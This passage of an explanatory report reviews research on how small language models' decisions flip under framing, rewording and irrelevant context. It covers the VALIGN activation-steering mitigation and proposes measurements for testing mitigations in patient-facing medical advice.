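*Framing Matters* gives 28.6% as the average share of decisions that flipped. In its detailed results, that is the figure for Llama-3.1-8B, while Mistral-7B flipped 21.9% and Qwen2.5-7B 32.3%. A control with ordinary paraphrases shows that framing caused only some of these flips. Averaged over the three models, the rates were:

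| Rewriting | Flips with framing | Flips with an ordinary paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Value emphasis | 41% | 20% |
| Time | 30% | 20% |
| Vividness | 13% | 15% |

Emphasizing a value clearly affected the model's choices, while vivid wording had no more effect than any other rewording. The framing always pushed against the model's original choice, so the rates at which it changed its choice reflect a hard test rather than everyday variation in wording. A changed choice isn't necessarily an error. If a patient describes her own case in terms of independence, her wording is evidence of what she values, but the same wording in a hospital's summary shouldn't affect her treatment.

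Hwang and colleagues then tried two simple prompts, and both made the decisions less stable. When told to evaluate objectively, the three models flipped 50.7%, 52.3% and 53.1% of decisions. Random choices between two options would flip about half the time. Telling the models to reason before choosing also increased flips, though they had only 150 tokens. All three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, and stronger ones might handle such instructions better.

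### Steering the model internally

The method that did reduce flips, VALIGN, combines a prompt with changes to the model's activations. The prompt tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and let its core values guide it. The researchers also ask the model what values it bases decisions on and record its activations at one layer, which gives a direction $\hat w$. They then compare activations for framed and unframed cases to find the four directions, $\hat v_1$ to $\hat v_4$, along which time and vividness move them most. When the model reads a new case, software changes its activations $h$ in two steps:

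$$h^*=h+\alpha\hat w,\qquad h'=h^*-\sum_{i=1}^{4}(h^*\cdot\hat v_i)\,\hat v_i$$

The addition moves the activations toward the model's reported values, by an amount that $\alpha$ controls. The subtraction removes their components along the four framing directions. If the activations were two numbers, (3, 2), and framing affected only the first, the subtraction would leave (0, 2).

With VALIGN, flips fell to 13.2% for Llama, 18.2% for Mistral and 21.1% for Qwen. The prompt contributed to the drop. Without it, Llama flipped 39.0% of the decisions with time framing, compared with 13.3% for the full method and 30.2% for the unmodified model. A prompt may therefore be useful when combined with changes to the activations, even though the two prompts tested alone were harmful.

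The method requires access to the model's activations while the model runs, and someone has to find the directions for each model. A hospital can do this with an open model on its own computers, but not through an ordinary interface to GPT or Claude, which returns only text.

VALIGN is also a poor fit for the patients in the Medicaid pilot because it anchors decisions to the model's own values rather than theirs. It might make a model less sensitive to both a hospital's wording and the patient's priorities. A low flip rate can't rule that out, since a model that always picks the first option never flips. Anyone adapting the method for patients would need to check that a change in the patient's statement still changes the recommendation when it should.

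### Exposure to irrelevant text

Assistants that search the web or read a patient's file also encounter text that should not affect the decision. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave eight models 24 everyday work decisions, each with a more cautious and a less cautious option, such as whether to check something once more. Some prompts began with a passage about things going wrong, like defects or shortages, and others with one about things going well. Without a passage, the models chose the less cautious option 43% of the time. Bad news lowered this by 25 percentage points on average and good news raised it by 25. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 50% to almost 0% after bad news.

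The researchers then told five open models to evaluate the passages critically. This reduced the effect of bad news by about 37%, but the effect of good news grew slightly. Even the reduction is ambiguous, because the reminder also made the models more cautious when there was no passage. The approximate rates, calculated from the published averages, were:

| | Less cautious choices, no passage | After bad news | Difference |
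|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 43% | 29% | 14 points |
| Reminder | 34% | 25% | 9 points |

The difference shrank because the first column fell more than the second. This can be mistaken for better use of information, a risk Zheng and colleagues call "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness". These choices had no correct answer, so nobody can say whether the extra caution was an improvement. The passages may also have been relevant, since a manager who reads about shortages elsewhere might sensibly keep more stock.

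A test with correct answers avoids both problems. The same five models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Reviews of packaging and other features outside the list more than doubled the probability of choosing the wrong product. Praise for the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19 points, and criticism raised it by 17. Mentioning a product seems to have mattered more than the opinion about it. If the same happens with treatments, asking a model to discuss the treatment it would choose for a patient with opposite values could make it more likely to choose that treatment.

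An objectivity reminder narrowed the gap between the effects of opposing Reddit opinions by 15% to 20%, but the objectivity instruction in *Framing Matters* made decisions less stable. The models, tasks and wording all differed, so "be objective" could help or harm in a new setting. Zheng and colleagues suggest making the final decision in a fresh context that contains only the criteria and the relevant facts. They didn't test this, but Jang and colleagues tried something similar, a separate labelling call, with mostly good results.

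### What to measure besides the size of the shift

A mitigation needs at least three measurements, each taken with and without it:

| Measurement | How to take it | Error it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Response to relevant values | Compare patients whom a panel of clinicians would advise differently | Ignoring the patient |
| Stability under irrelevant changes | Reword the case, or add a preference or passage that the panel considers irrelevant | Overreaction and sensitivity to wording |
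| Quality of the recommendation | Have clinicians judge the advice to every patient, including those who state no value | A general shift that makes advice worse |

The adequate trial described earlier covers the first and third, as well as the cases from the second in which opposite values call for the same advice. It would also need reworded cases and irrelevant passages. Framed versions should be compared with ordinary paraphrases, because paraphrasing alone flipped about a fifth of the decisions in *Framing Matters*. The tester should also report scores for the unframed and unexposed cases, so that readers can see any change in the baseline.

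The first two measurements have to be read together. Suppose a plain prompt leads a model to change its recommendation in 50% of the cases where a value should change it and in 10% of those where it shouldn't. A new prompt raises these rates to 80% and 33%. Signal detection theory summarizes how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart as

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where $H$ is the first rate, $F$ is the second, and $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. The plain prompt gives 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 and the new one gives 0.84 − (−0.44) = 1.28. On the usual assumption that both kinds of case vary equally, the new prompt made the model readier to change its advice and no better at recognizing when it should. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of case is and how much harm each error does.
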